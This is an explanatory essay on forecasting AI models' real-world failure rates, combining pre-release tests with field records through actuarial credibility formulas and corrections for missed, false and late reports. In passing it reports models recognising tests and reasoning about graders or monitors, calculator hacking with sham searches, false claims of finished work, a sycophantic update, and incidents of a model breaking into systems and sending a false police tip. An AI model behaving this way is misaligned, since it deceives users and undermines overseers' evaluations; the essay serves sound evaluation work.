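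Improvements to OpenAI's forecasting method have also interrupted the track record of its forecasts. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) forecast 56 harassment failures per 100,000 turns and warned of "sometimes significant biases" in such estimates. By the release of GPT-5.6, the method had changed too much for OpenAI to fairly compare GPT-5.5's forecasts with its rates in use. With the new method, OpenAI forecast 8.6 harassment failures per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.6 Sol but found no significant change in harassment between the two models. Most of the apparent sixfold improvement therefore probably came from the change in method. A developer could keep its track record continuous by running the old and new methods side by side for one release.

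Failure rates in use also change from week to week. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical category, weekly rates within a deployment varied more than the rate changed from one model to the next. For the most variable quarter of categories, the change between models was larger. Changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of the weekly variation. A forecast of one fixed rate can't match every week, and the realised rates for GPT-5.4 cover only two weeks in March.

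Tests can also overstate a problem. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report on the August versions of that model, describes simulated conversations with difficult users about self-harm. The share of unsafe replies was 9.9% for the new version of Sol and 3.3% for the model it replaced. OpenAI saw no such increase in online experiments with the new models, and was still investigating the discrepancy at release. The simulated conversations were deliberately hard, so the result wasn't a forecast of the failure rate in use, and reading it as one would have been misleading.

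Coding agents are harder to simulate than chat because they edit files, run programs and contact other services. Testing an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead took coding sessions by OpenAI employees and had another model simulate the tools' responses. They gave the simulating model the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only access to network services.

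A judge model then saw a real and a simulated version of each session and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. For GPT-5.6 Sol the figure was 42%. A convincing simulation can still give inaccurate rates, but there is some evidence on accuracy too. The simulation predicted more severe misbehaviour for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored employees' real use.

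### Whether the model treats the simulation as a test

If a model behaved well only when it expected a test, any forecast of its failure rate based on tests would be too low. Williams and colleagues looked for signs of this in GPT-5.2. They gave transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. The copy classed at least 98.9% of transcripts from each kind of traditional test as evaluations, but only 5.4% of real conversations. OpenAI gives a figure of 5.1% for simulated conversations. The real conversations that the copy misclassified mostly involved people informally trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

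A model might be able to recognise a test without considering whether it is in one, so the team also searched its written reasoning. Explicit remarks about an alignment test appeared in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from traditional alignment tests. Reasoning about graders or monitors appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of the alignment tests. On all three measures, the simulation came within a factor of 2.6 of real use. Awareness of testing is therefore unlikely to explain much of the error in the forecasts for ordinary chat.

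Later results for coding are less reassuring. OpenAI found signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of GPT-6 Astra's simulated coding sessions, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. The comparison with the original sessions is not exact because several models produced them. OpenAI puts more weight on the judge test, in which Astra's simulated sessions passed as real 42.6% of the time. Astra had 53% fewer severe flags than Sol, and a similar 57% fewer when every task in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test was excluded. That check can't detect awareness that a model leaves out of its reasoning.

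It is also unclear how much of this awareness the simulation causes. In a forum discussion of the study by Williams and colleagues, one commenter attributes some of the awareness to tool errors and files that change unexpectedly, both of which also happen in real use. Still, an evaluator should hesitate to apply the errors measured for GPT-5.4 in chat to a newer model working as a coding agent.

### Forecasts from public conversations

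Outside evaluators usually can't see a company's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. The people in those conversations had agreed to share their chats in return for free access to older OpenAI models. The average error rose from 1.75 to 2.44. Tests with WildChat still identified which of two models would fail more often in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

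*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended this to five models and 19 categories. 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the rate in use. When the grader couldn't see the model's private reasoning, as an outsider couldn't, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 3.6 to 4.0.

Forecast errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely tied to agents and tools, such as lying about a tool's output, than for the rest. This is unsurprising because about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Sheahan and Carroll conclude that outsiders need newer public data that include work with tools.

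### From past errors to a credibility constant

Williams and colleagues did not calculate a credibility constant, but their table of forecast and realised rates for GPT-5.4 has the data needed to do so. The calculations below use that table and are not results from the study.

1. For each of the 20 categories, take the natural logarithm of the realised rate divided by the forecast. Calculator hacking gives log(35.2/1.7), or 3.03. Violent wrongdoing, where both rates were 15.9, gives zero.
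2. Average the logarithms. The result is 0.39, which corresponds to a ratio of 1.48. Failures in use were typically about one and a half times as common as forecast.
3. Calculate the variance of the logarithms around that average, *σ*². It is 0.63, or 0.26 without calculator hacking.
4. Convert the variance to a CV. If the logarithms follow a normal distribution, CV² = *e*^(*σ*²) − 1.

The field record and the tests count equally when the number of expected failures, *m*, equals 1/CV². The same steps work for the forecast that nothing would change:

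| Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Typical ratio of realised to forecast rate | *σ*² | CV | Expected failures at which *Z* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, all 20 categories | 1.48 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 1.1 |
| Simulation, without calculator hacking | 1.29 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 3.4 |
| Previous model's rates, all 20 categories | 1.16 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 1.3 |
| Previous model's rates, without calculator hacking | 1.10 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 1.3 |

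So the field record should receive half the weight once the forecast implies somewhere between one and three and a half failures.

The table also shows that one category, calculator hacking, removes the simulation's whole advantage over the naive forecast based on the previous model's rates. Without that category, the simulation's errors have less than half the variance of the naive forecast's. Averaging the two forecasts on the logarithmic scale gives an error variance of 0.50 over all 20 categories, lower than either forecast alone, so an evaluator who has both should probably use both.

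These variances are slightly too large, by about 0.01, because the realised rates come from a finite sample of about 700,000 turns and so differ by chance from the true rates. Chance in the simulation also adds to the variances, but it should be counted because it is one reason the forecast is unreliable.

Before weighting the forecasts, the evaluator should correct their bias. Multiplying them by 1.5 seems sensible, though the exact factor is uncertain. If the 20 categories were independent, the 95% interval for the typical ratio would run from 1.0 to 2.1. Bühlmann's formula also needs the ordinary average of the ratios, whereas the table gives the geometric average. Without calculator hacking, the ordinary average is also about 1.5. Including it raises the average to about 2.0 under the lognormal assumption, but one bad forecast is weak evidence for such a large increase.

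In the opening case, the correction raises the prediction from 20 to 30 per 100,000, so the evaluator should have expected three failures in 10,000 turns instead of two, which makes the five observed failures less surprising. Using all 20 categories, *k* is about 3,800 turns, *Z* is 0.73 and the revised rate is 44.5 per 100,000. Without calculator hacking, *k* is about 11,200 turns, *Z* is 0.47 and the revised rate is 39.4. The assumed CV of 1, with no correction for bias, gave 40. The choice of categories changes *Z* considerably but moves the revised rate by only about five failures per 100,000, because the corrected prediction is closer to the observed rate.

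Calculator hacking belongs in the data even though OpenAI thinks it has fixed the likely cause. The next large error will probably have a different cause, and an evaluator who removes each outlier after explaining it will always conclude that the tests are reliable. The outlier also suggests that a lognormal distribution is too simple, because most forecasts were fairly good and one was terrible. The formula therefore gives too much weight to a record close to the forecast and too little to one far above it. An evaluator could write this correction into the rule before seeing any reports, for example by using 3.4 expected failures for ordinary surprises and 1.1 once the observed rate exceeds five times the forecast.

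The estimate also covers only one developer's forecasts for one release, made with a version of the method that has since changed. The 20 categories may not be comparable, since a grader can probably recognise graphic violence more consistently than concealed uncertainty. Even if they were comparable and independent, 19 categories would be too few to estimate the lower variance precisely, and the equal-weight point could lie anywhere from 1.3 to 6.3 expected failures.

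A partial check is possible, because Williams and colleagues also give forecasts and outcomes for nine content categories in the two earlier releases:

| Release, nine content categories | Typical ratio of realised to forecast rate | *σ*² | Expected failures at which *Z* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1.33 | 0.11 | 8.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.42 | 0.64 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.34 | 0.22 | 4.1 |

The bias is much more stable than the variance. In all three releases, these failures were typically 30% to 40% more common than forecast, which considerably strengthens the case for correcting future forecasts. The variance differs about sixfold between releases, partly because some of the lowest rates in the earlier releases were estimated from only a few failures. An evaluator who estimated *k* from GPT-5.1 alone would have trusted the tests for GPT-5.2 far too much.

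For forecasts from public data, Sheahan and Carroll's range allows a rough calculation. If 95% of errors fall within a factor of 11 and their logarithms are normally distributed around zero, *σ*² is about 1.5 and the equal-weight point is about 0.3 expected failures. An outside evaluator with only WildChat to forecast from should therefore let even a very small field record outweigh the forecast.

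### Scoring evaluators on their predictions

Better estimates of the variance need many more forecasts, from more developers. Alan Chan's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* (2024) proposes a procedure, called a prediction evaluation, that could produce some of them. A developer tests a model as usual. A regulator then designs further tests of the same general kind and describes them to the developer, but doesn't let it run them. The developer predicts whether the model will succeed at each task, and the regulator then runs the tests and scores the predictions. If they are little better than chance, the regulator might demand more testing, require closer monitoring or delay the release.

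Chan raises doubts about scoring developers on their predictions. A developer who is unsure how far results generalise could run a wider range of tests instead of predicting anything. And if nobody can predict such results well, scoring individual developers would reveal little more than that. These objections are weaker when the prediction is about actual use, because testing before release cannot replace comparing the prediction with what happens afterwards.

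Chan's version would need two changes before it could supply a credibility constant. Developers would have to forecast rates, because yes-or-no answers do not show how far a predicted rate was from the true one. The outcomes would also have to come from actual use, because developers who can predict one test's results from another's may not be able to predict what happens with real users. Williams and colleagues' procedure already has both features, and a regulator or outside evaluator could ask other developers to register forecasts in the same form.

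Chan points out that underestimating a danger usually harms society more than overestimating it, but that a scoring rule that penalised underestimates more heavily would encourage developers to exaggerate every risk. The likelihood score avoids this, because a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the rate they actually believe. The extra caution can then come in the decision about release.

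The standard error of an estimated variance is about a third of the variance with 20 independent forecasts and about a tenth with 200. But forecasts for a single release share the same software and users, so 20 categories in each of ten releases would be much more informative than 200 categories in one.

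## Missed, false and late reports of failure

The realised rates in those comparisons came from an automated grader, which can miss failures and flag harmless replies. Other field records have worse gaps, because a failure enters the record only if a person or a program notices it, recognises it as a failure and reports it, and some cases are lost at each step. An evaluator who ignores these losses will apply even the right *Z* to the wrong failure rate.

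| Route into the record | What it tends to miss | Does it come with exposure? |
|---|---|---|
| Automated grader run on a sample of use | Failures outside its categories, or visible only across several turns | Yes, the number of turns graded |
| Reports from users | Failures that users can't see or don't bother to report | Only if the developer supplies it |
| Incident database | Anything that never reached the news or a public document | No |
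| Mandatory reports | Anything outside the legal definition, or that the company never heard about | Sometimes |

Vadlamani and colleagues point out that no single auditor can see everything. A company's staff can inspect the model and its training, while users come across behaviour that may never arise in a controlled test.

### Counts without exposure

The AI Incident Database is a public index of harms and near harms involving AI, compiled largely from news stories and official releases. One new entry in September 2026 described an AI medical scribe that had reportedly added a false claim of drug use to a patient's record. Such an entry can alert an evaluator to a kind of failure that no test covered. It can't be used to work out how often the failure happens, because the database doesn't include the number of appointments that the scribe recorded correctly. *Aggregated Individual Reporting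 for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) argues that adding up such entries gives, at best, the approximate frequency of news events.

Legally required reports are more systematic but have similar problems. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines two American reporting schemes for self-driving cars. California required companies to report their test mileage and disengagements, the occasions when a car left automated mode. Anyone could calculate disengagements per mile from these reports, but the state's motor vehicle department warns that they are not meant for comparing companies. Companies choose their own routes and conditions, and the reports left out driving on private roads and outside California.

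The second scheme, run by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, collects crash reports but not mileage. Several reports can describe one crash, and some companies learn more than others about the crashes their cars are in. A company with better data from its cars may therefore look more dangerous. An AI developer that improves its monitoring could look more dangerous for the same reason, since it would record more failures even if the model had not changed.

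Lin and colleagues contrast these schemes with a study of 7.14 million miles driven by Waymo's cars without a human driver, which compared the crash rate with benchmarks for human drivers. That study needed mileage data from the company, which also had an interest in the result. As a remedy, Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", a written statement of the claim, the outcome, the exposure, the conditions of use, how the data arose and the basis of comparison. The proposal is conceptual, and nobody has yet shown how well it works outside driving. Still, the advice to plan the exposure data before deployment seems sound. A developer who wants to know the failure rate per turn when the model has a browser must log which turns had one, and may not be able to reconstruct this later.

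### When most flags are false

An evaluator who runs a grader on a million turns at least knows how many turns were checked. Suppose ten of those turns are failures, a true rate of 1 per 100,000, and the grader catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless turns. It will flag about eight failures and 100 harmless turns. An evaluator who counted all 108 flags as failures would report 10.8 failures per 100,000 turns, nearly 11 times the true rate.

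The standard correction is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978. Let *h* be the share of turns that the grader flags, *c* the share of failures it catches, *a* the share of harmless turns it wrongly flags, and *λ* the true failure rate. Flags come from both kinds of turn, so

*h* = *cλ* + *a*(1 − *λ*), which gives *λ* = (*h* − *a*)/(*c* − *a*).

Here that is (0.000108 − 0.0001)/(0.8 − 0.0001), or 1 per 100,000, which is the correct rate. In practice the evaluator has to estimate *c* and *a*. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating them from a calibration set, a sample whose true labels are known, and gives a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in both.

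The corrected rate can still be very imprecise. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when *c* − *a* is small. In this example the rate is imprecise even though *c* − *a* is almost 0.8, because false flags outnumber true ones by more than ten to one. Chance alone moves the total by about ten flags in either direction, more than the eight true flags the evaluator is trying to detect. About one time in five, the grader would produce fewer than 100 flags, so the formula would return a negative failure rate.

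This imprecision should lower *Z*. Bühlmann's weight can be rewritten as *v*/(*v* + *E*), where *v* is the variance of the true rate around the prediction and *E* is the variance of the error in the observed rate. Suppose the tests predicted 1 failure per 100,000 turns, or ten per million, with a CV of 1. Measured in failures per million turns, *v* is then 100. For a record of a million turns, the weights are as follows:

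| How the evaluator counts failures | Typical error, in failures per million turns | *Z* |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect grader | 3.2 | 0.91 |
| The grader above, with *c* and *a* known exactly | 13 | 0.37 |
| The same, with *a* estimated from 1 million harmless turns | 18 | 0.24 |
| The same, with *a* estimated from 100,000 harmless turns | 42 | 0.05 |
| The grader above, with people checking every flag | 3.5 | 0.89 |

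A calibration set of 100,000 harmless turns would produce only about ten false flags, too few to measure *a* precisely. Uncertainty about *c* matters much less here. If the grader's catch rate were 70% or 90% instead of 80%, the estimate would be wrong by only about an eighth.

The last row of the table suggests that the best remedy is to have people read all 108 flagged turns. If they can reliably tell the eight real failures from the 100 false alarms, the evidence regains nearly all the weight that the false alarms removed. The evaluator then only has to divide the eight confirmed failures by 0.8 to allow for those the grader missed.

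False alarms can also make a safety test look more accurate than it is. Williams and colleagues used one grader for both simulated and real conversations. If the grader misses the same share of failures in each, the ratio of the two failure rates doesn't change, but adding the same number of false alarms to both moves the ratio closer to 1. Suppose a test implies 1 failure per 100,000, the true rate in use is 3, and the grader catches 80% of real failures but adds ten false flags per 100,000 to both. The evaluator sees 10.8 and 12.4, so a threefold error looks like a 15% error. A CV calculated from such figures would be too low, and the evaluator would trust the tests too much.

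Sometimes there are too many flags for people to read. In 2026 Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, many from tests and training, for cases in which its Claude models had broken into outside computer systems. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found only the four incidents Anthropic already knew about, or one for every 2.3 million flags.

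Finding the known incidents again is a useful check on how much a search misses, but there are only four of them. A search that caught only 47% of such incidents would find all four about 5% of the time. The four may also be easier to find than others, since earlier searches found them.

### Failures that a grader never flags

The catch rate is hard to measure when failures are rare. In the example, the grader misses two failures among nearly a million unflagged turns, so a person who read 1,000 of those turns at random would have about a 0.2% chance of finding one. An evaluator can instead run the grader on known failures from red-team tests and past incidents. The resulting estimate will probably be too high, because it uses only failures that somebody noticed.

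When failures are common, people can find the missed ones by reading every conversation. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) reports such a review for a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand, using conversations with a program that imitated customers. In one batch of 100 conversations, the automated check that decides whether the agent passes flagged no failures. Human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in the same batch, so the 95% upper limit on the share of defects that the check catches is about 13%.

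The cause was partly that the pass-or-fail check covered only crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules. It did not use the scores or notes from the language model that graded each conversation. That model scored intent, brand voice and personalisation, and could add a note about a suspected bug. It added one in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 described problems with the cart or with confirming an order, and the model filed 113 of those under brand voice because it had no suitable category.

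If a check never flags a certain kind of failure and never flags a harmless turn, *c* and *a* are both zero, and the correction formula divides zero by zero. The evaluator then learns nothing about the failure rate, however many turns the check covers. Zhang and colleagues studied one product, with a grader that had no category for safety, so their figures shouldn't be applied to the graders that AI developers use. Still, before treating a count of zero failures as evidence, an evaluator should run known failures through the whole process to see whether they reach the final count.

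### What silence from users is worth

User reports contain few false alarms if someone checks each one, but evaluators usually don't know what share of failures users report. Suppose an evaluator expects ten failures based on the tests but receives no reports. If users report half of all failures, the evaluator should have expected five reports. The Poisson probability of receiving none is *e*^(−5), or 0.7%, so the absence of reports is strong evidence that the tests overstated the failure rate.

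Suppose the evaluator has no idea what share *r* of failures users report and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The probability of silence is then the average of *e*^(−10*r*) over that range, which is 10%. This is about 15 times higher, so the same silence is much weaker evidence against the prediction.

More use doesn't solve the problem of not knowing what share of failures users report. With a gamma prior for the failure rate and a coefficient of variation of 1, if 10 failures were expected and none are reported, the estimated rate falls to 17% of the predicted rate when users are known to report half of failures, and to 38% when the share is unknown. With ten times as much use, 100 expected failures and still no reports, the estimates fall to 2% and 21%. The estimate falls less when the share is unknown because a longer period without reports makes it more likely that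 failures are rare, but also that users hardly ever report them.

For some failures, such as the sham searches of calculator hacking, the share that users report is probably close to zero, because most users had no reason to suspect anything. A false claim that work is finished is easier to discover, though perhaps only weeks later. An evaluator can estimate the share by checking a sample of use. If graders and reviewers find 40 failures in the sample and users had reported two of them, the share is roughly 5%.

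### Making use of volunteers' reports

Dai and colleagues propose a much more systematic form of user reporting, called aggregated individual reporting. Anyone affected by a particular AI system could report a bad experience with it. The organisation running the scheme would look for patterns as reports accumulate, and act when a pattern met certain conditions. Dai and colleagues know of no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

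Their main example is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI released in April 2025. Users complained online that the model had become sycophantic, validating conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medicines. OpenAI had not identified the problem before release, and it withdrew the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues think likes and reposts on Twitter crudely added up the complaints. Around the same time, Reddit users described severe mental health crises that appeared to involve ChatGPT, but their reports did not lead to a comparably decisive response. That problem was also harder to fix, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge, so the comparison is only suggestive.

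Analysts search VAERS, the US reporting system for vaccine side effects, for vaccines with unusually many reports of a particular condition. Doctors first noticed heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination in individual cases, and later analysis of VAERS reports showed that the added risk was concentrated in younger men. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, by contrast, passes each complaint to the bank concerned. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or new law that came from analysing these complaints together, although academics have found troubling patterns in them.

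People who volunteer reports are a biased sample. They report what annoys them and what they can see, some groups complain more readily than others, and a coordinated campaign could flood the scheme. Dai and colleagues accept that this is a serious objection, but reply that researchers have developed ways to estimate differences in reporting, and that only a real scheme would show how large the problem is for AI. One of their earlier methods, designed to find groups that an algorithm treats unfairly, assumes a limit on how much groups differ in their willingness to report, and its conclusions depend on that limit. If one group sends three times as many reports per user as another, the difference is evidence about the system only if the groups' willingness to report differs by less than a factor of three.

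The objection is decisive against reading a failure rate directly from volunteers' reports. It is much weaker against using them to discover new kinds of failure, since one well-documented report can reveal a problem that no grader was looking for. Reports can also reveal changes between two successive models. If users are equally willing to report failures of both, an evaluator can compare the models' reports per turn without knowing what share of failures users report. News coverage can quickly change how willing users are to report, so a sudden rise in reports is a reason to check a sample of use before revising the failure rate.

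### Reports that come late

A failure may be missing from the record because nobody has reported it yet. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while making up and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report it. One of the four break-ins that Anthropic found happened in January 2026 but came to light only in August. The AI Incident Database can lag further behind. It added an October 2024 knife attack, reportedly planned with ChatGPT, in September 2026, shortly before the attacker's trial.

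Insurers call such claims "incurred but not reported". Bornhuetter and Ferguson, in *The Actuary and IBNR* (1972), describe a way to allow for them that needs two inputs: the total that the insurer expected before any claims arrived, and the share of claims that usually arrive by a given age. The estimate is

estimated total = reported so far + (1 − share usually reported by now) × expected total.

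In Bornhuetter and Ferguson's worked example, an insurer expects losses of $7.6 million for 1971. By the end of that year, $4.25 million has been reported, and based on past experience the insurer expects 60.6% of losses to have appeared by then. Their method adds the other 39.4% of the expected losses, about $2.99 million, to the reported losses, for a total of $7.24 million. The chain ladder, an alternative method, divides the reported losses by 0.606 and gives about $7.01 million. Bornhuetter and Ferguson prefer to rely on the expected losses when there is little data or a line of business is new, because dividing by a small share greatly magnifies the effect of one unusual claim.

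The same method works for an AI model that has been in use for a month. Suppose the model has produced 100,000 turns, the tests predicted 20 failures, and users and staff have reported 12. If only 40% of failures usually come to light by this point, only eight reports were due, so the model is doing worse than expected. An evaluator who compared the 12 reports with the 20 predicted failures might conclude that it is doing better. The Bornhuetter–Ferguson estimate is 12 + 0.6 × 20, or 24 failures per 100,000 turns. The chain ladder estimate is 12/0.4, or 30.

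Mack (2000), in *Credible Claims Reserves*, shows that the Bornhuetter–Ferguson total is a weighted average of the chain-ladder total and the expected total. The weight on the chain-ladder total is the share usually reported by now. Here that gives 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 20 = 24, as before. The method is therefore a credibility formula in which *Z* rises from 0 to 1 as the reports come in.

Unlike Bühlmann's *Z*, this weight depends only on the age of the record. If the deployment had produced 10 million turns and 1,200 reports, the method would still give 24 per 100,000, although chance could no longer explain the excess over the 800 reports expected by then. Bühlmann's formula can allow for delay if the evaluator counts only 40% of the exposure, so that the original 100,000 turns count as 40,000. With a CV of 1, *Z* is then 0.89 and the revised rate is 28.9 per 100,000. Mack recommends applying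 the Bornhuetter–Ferguson method twice, with the first answer as the new expected total. This gives a rate of 26.4. In Mack's model, applying the method twice almost always has a smaller average squared error than either the chain ladder or a single application.

An AI developer may not know the reporting pattern well, which favors the simpler method. If the true share were between 25% and 60%, the chain-ladder rate could range from 20 to 48, but the Bornhuetter–Ferguson rate would stay between 20 and 27. The Bornhuetter–Ferguson method therefore seems the better choice for the first few releases. Once a developer has measured the delays on several models, Bühlmann's formula with reduced exposure makes better use of a large record.

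To measure reporting delays, a developer has to log both when each failure happened and when it was reported, as Bornhuetter and Ferguson require for insurance claims. The share of failures reported so far also depends on how quickly use is growing. Suppose that 55% of failures from the first week of the month have been reported, and 45%, 35% and 25% of those from the next three weeks. With equal use each week, the overall share is 40%. If use doubled every week, the share would be only 32%, because most use would be recent.

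The correction for delay doesn't cover failures that nobody will ever report. If users and staff eventually report only half of all failures, the tests' prediction of 20 failures implies ten reports. The Bornhuetter–Ferguson estimate is then 12 + 0.6 × 10, or 18 eventual reports. Because those are half of all failures, the estimated rate is 36 failures per 100,000 turns, three times the rate based on only the 12 reports received so far.

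## Combining evidence from different kinds of use

Even after correcting for missed, false and late reports, an evaluator has only an average failure rate across everything people did with the model. That average can hide a dangerous use, and it can change even if the model stays the same. In the invented figures below, a model is used in three deployment contexts, and its true failure rate in each is the same in March and April.

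| Deployment context | Failures per 100,000 tasks | March tasks | March failures | April tasks | April failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat | 10 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 900,000 | 90 |
| Document work | 18 | 50,000 | 9 | 100,000 | 18 |
| Autonomous coding | 200 | 2,000 | 4 | 52,000 | 104 |
| All | 10.7, then 20.2 | 1,052,000 | 113 | 1,052,000 | 212 |

The March average is close to the rate for chat because 95% of the tasks were chat, and it doesn't show that the model fails 20 times as often on coding. The average nearly doubled in April only because people gave the model more coding work. Even if the developer had cut the rate in every context by a fifth, the average would still have risen to 16.1.

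An overall success rate on real data can hide a weak context in the same way. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, tested an image-recognition model on road scenes. It detected 65.3% of 24,650 pedestrians overall and 65.0% of those in clear daylight, but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. If detections were independent, a model with a 65.3% success rate would do this badly in about one in 18,000 samples of 22 pedestrians. Some of the 22 may have appeared in the same image, which would weaken the evidence, but the drop is still hard to dismiss.

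If an evaluator treats each context separately, many contexts will have almost no data. The test images contained one truck in fog at night, and the model missed it, so the observed success rate was zero. Herd and colleagues give each context a flat prior worth two observations, which raises the estimate to one third. Their method does not use the model's record with trucks in other weather, which is surely relevant.

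### Sharing evidence through a common mean

In 1970 Hans Bühlmann and Erwin Straub extended the single-group formula to several groups with different amounts of exposure. For a context with *w* tasks, the weight on its own record keeps the earlier form:

*Z* = *w*/(*w* + *k*), with *k* = *s*/*v*.

The remaining weight goes to the collective mean *M*, an average over all the contexts, instead of the pre-deployment estimate. *s* is still the average variance of a single task's outcome, but *v* now measures how much the contexts' true failure rates vary around their common average, not how far off the tests are. An evaluator therefore can't carry a *k* over from one use of the formula to the other.

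The actuary Gary Venter, in *Credibility Theory for Dummies*, finds *M* with a general rule: to combine independent estimates, weight each by the reciprocal of its expected squared error. As an estimate of the common average, one context's observed rate has an expected squared error of *v* + *s*/*w*, and the reciprocal of this is proportional to *Z*. So *M* is the average of the observed rates weighted by *Z*, not by the number of tasks. With a *k* of 50,000 tasks, chat gets 64% of the weight in *M* instead of 95%, and *M* is 17.6 per 100,000. The March record then gives:

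| Deployment context | Tasks | Observed rate per 100,000 | *Z* | Revised rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat | 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.95 | 10.4 |
| Document work | 50,000 | 18 | 0.50 | 17.8 |
| Autonomous coding | 2,000 | 200 | 0.04 | 24.6 |

*Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* shows that this choice of *M* keeps the estimates in balance. If the evaluator multiplies each revised rate by its number of tasks and adds the results, the total is 113 failures, the number observed.

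### Estimating how much contexts differ

The evaluator needs both variances to find *k*. If failures are rare and independent, *s* is close to the pooled failure rate. Otherwise the evaluator can estimate *s* from how much each context's rate varies from week to week. To do this, the evaluator squares the difference between each weekly rate and that context's overall rate, then multiplies the result by the number of tasks in that context that week. The estimate is the sum of these products divided by the difference between the number of weekly rates and the number of contexts.

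The variance between contexts is harder to estimate, because observed rates would differ by chance even if the true rates were equal. The textbook's estimate subtracts the differences that chance would produce:

*v* = [Σ*w*(*X* − *P*)² − (*r* − 1)*s*] / (*W* − Σ*w*²/*W*),

where *X* is a context's observed rate, *r* the number of contexts, *W* the total number of tasks and *P* the pooled rate. When the observed rates are closer together than chance would usually put them, the numerator is negative. A variance can't be negative, so the method then fails to give a *k*. Actuaries often use zero instead, which gives every context the same rate. This is a risky default for a safety evaluator, because a few sparse records can easily fail to reveal a real difference.

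The estimate is also very unstable when there are few contexts. The *k* of 50,000 is rounded from about 49,000, the result of applying the formula to chat and document work alone. If document work had produced eight failures instead of nine, *k* would have been about 143,000, and with ten it would have been 27,000. With seven, the estimated variance would have been negative.

Including coding raises its revised rate from 24.6 to 139 per 100,000, because the formula then gives a *k* of about 1,500 and coding's own record gets a weight of 0.58. The four failures in coding, the smallest context, have this effect mainly because they show that contexts can differ far more than the first two suggested.

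### When the least-used context is the most dangerous

An evaluator who kept *k* at 50,000 would report that coding fails 24.6 times per 100,000 tasks. If that were the true rate, about one in 600 records of 2,000 tasks would contain four or more failures. Coding's own record of four failures in 2,000 tasks gives a 95% interval of 55 to 512 per 100,000. The estimate is low because setting *k* at 50,000 means assuming that true rates typically differ from the common average by about 5 per 100,000. Before accepting any revised rate, an evaluator should check how likely the context's own record would be if that rate were true.

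This is a serious objection to the model, because new and powerful uses of AI often start with few users. Bühlmann–Straub keeps the average squared error across all contexts low, but it can still be badly wrong about one of them. Venter describes a similar problem in workplace accident insurance, where small employers' accident costs sometimes differ more from the average than large employers' do. The average is then less relevant to small employers, so their own records deserve more weight. In a simple version of Venter's correction, *Z* becomes (*w* + *B*)/(*w* + *B* + *k*), where a larger *B* means that small groups differ more. If *B* is also 50,000, coding's weight rises from 0.04 to 0.51. But some rarely used contexts are harmless, so the evaluator needs a reason to expect unusual risk in small contexts before applying this correction.

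A more direct remedy is to group contexts by known risk features, such as whether the model can delete files or act without approval. Suppose other agents with the same powers failed 36 times in 40,000 tasks, or 90 times per 100,000. If the weight not given to coding's own record goes to that rate instead of the mean for all contexts, the estimate for coding is 94 per 100,000, even with a *Z* of 0.04. A hierarchical model extends this to several levels, so that the estimate for coding uses the records of other agents, and the estimate for agents as a group uses the record of the whole model.

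The evaluator can also make a separate pre-deployment estimate for the context. Suppose tests with realistic coding tasks had predicted 120 failures per 100,000, with a CV of 1. That prediction implies 2.4 failures in 2,000 tasks, so the record gets a weight of 0.71 under the single-group formula, and the revised rate is 176 per 100,000. This seems the best of the remedies where a suitable test exists, because the remaining weight goes to tests of coding.

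Evidence from other contexts can still show how far off the tests' predictions usually are. If the tests had predicted rates of 8 for chat and 15 for document work, the ratios of observed to predicted failures would be 1.25 for chat, 1.2 for document work and 1.67 for coding, although the rates differ twentyfold. The overall ratio is 1.26, so the coding forecast would rise to 151 even if coding's own record received no weight. Applying ratios across contexts is safer than applying rates, but it assumes that the tests' errors are similar in every context. Sheahan and Carroll found much larger errors for behaviour involving tools, which is a reason to doubt this assumption for agents.

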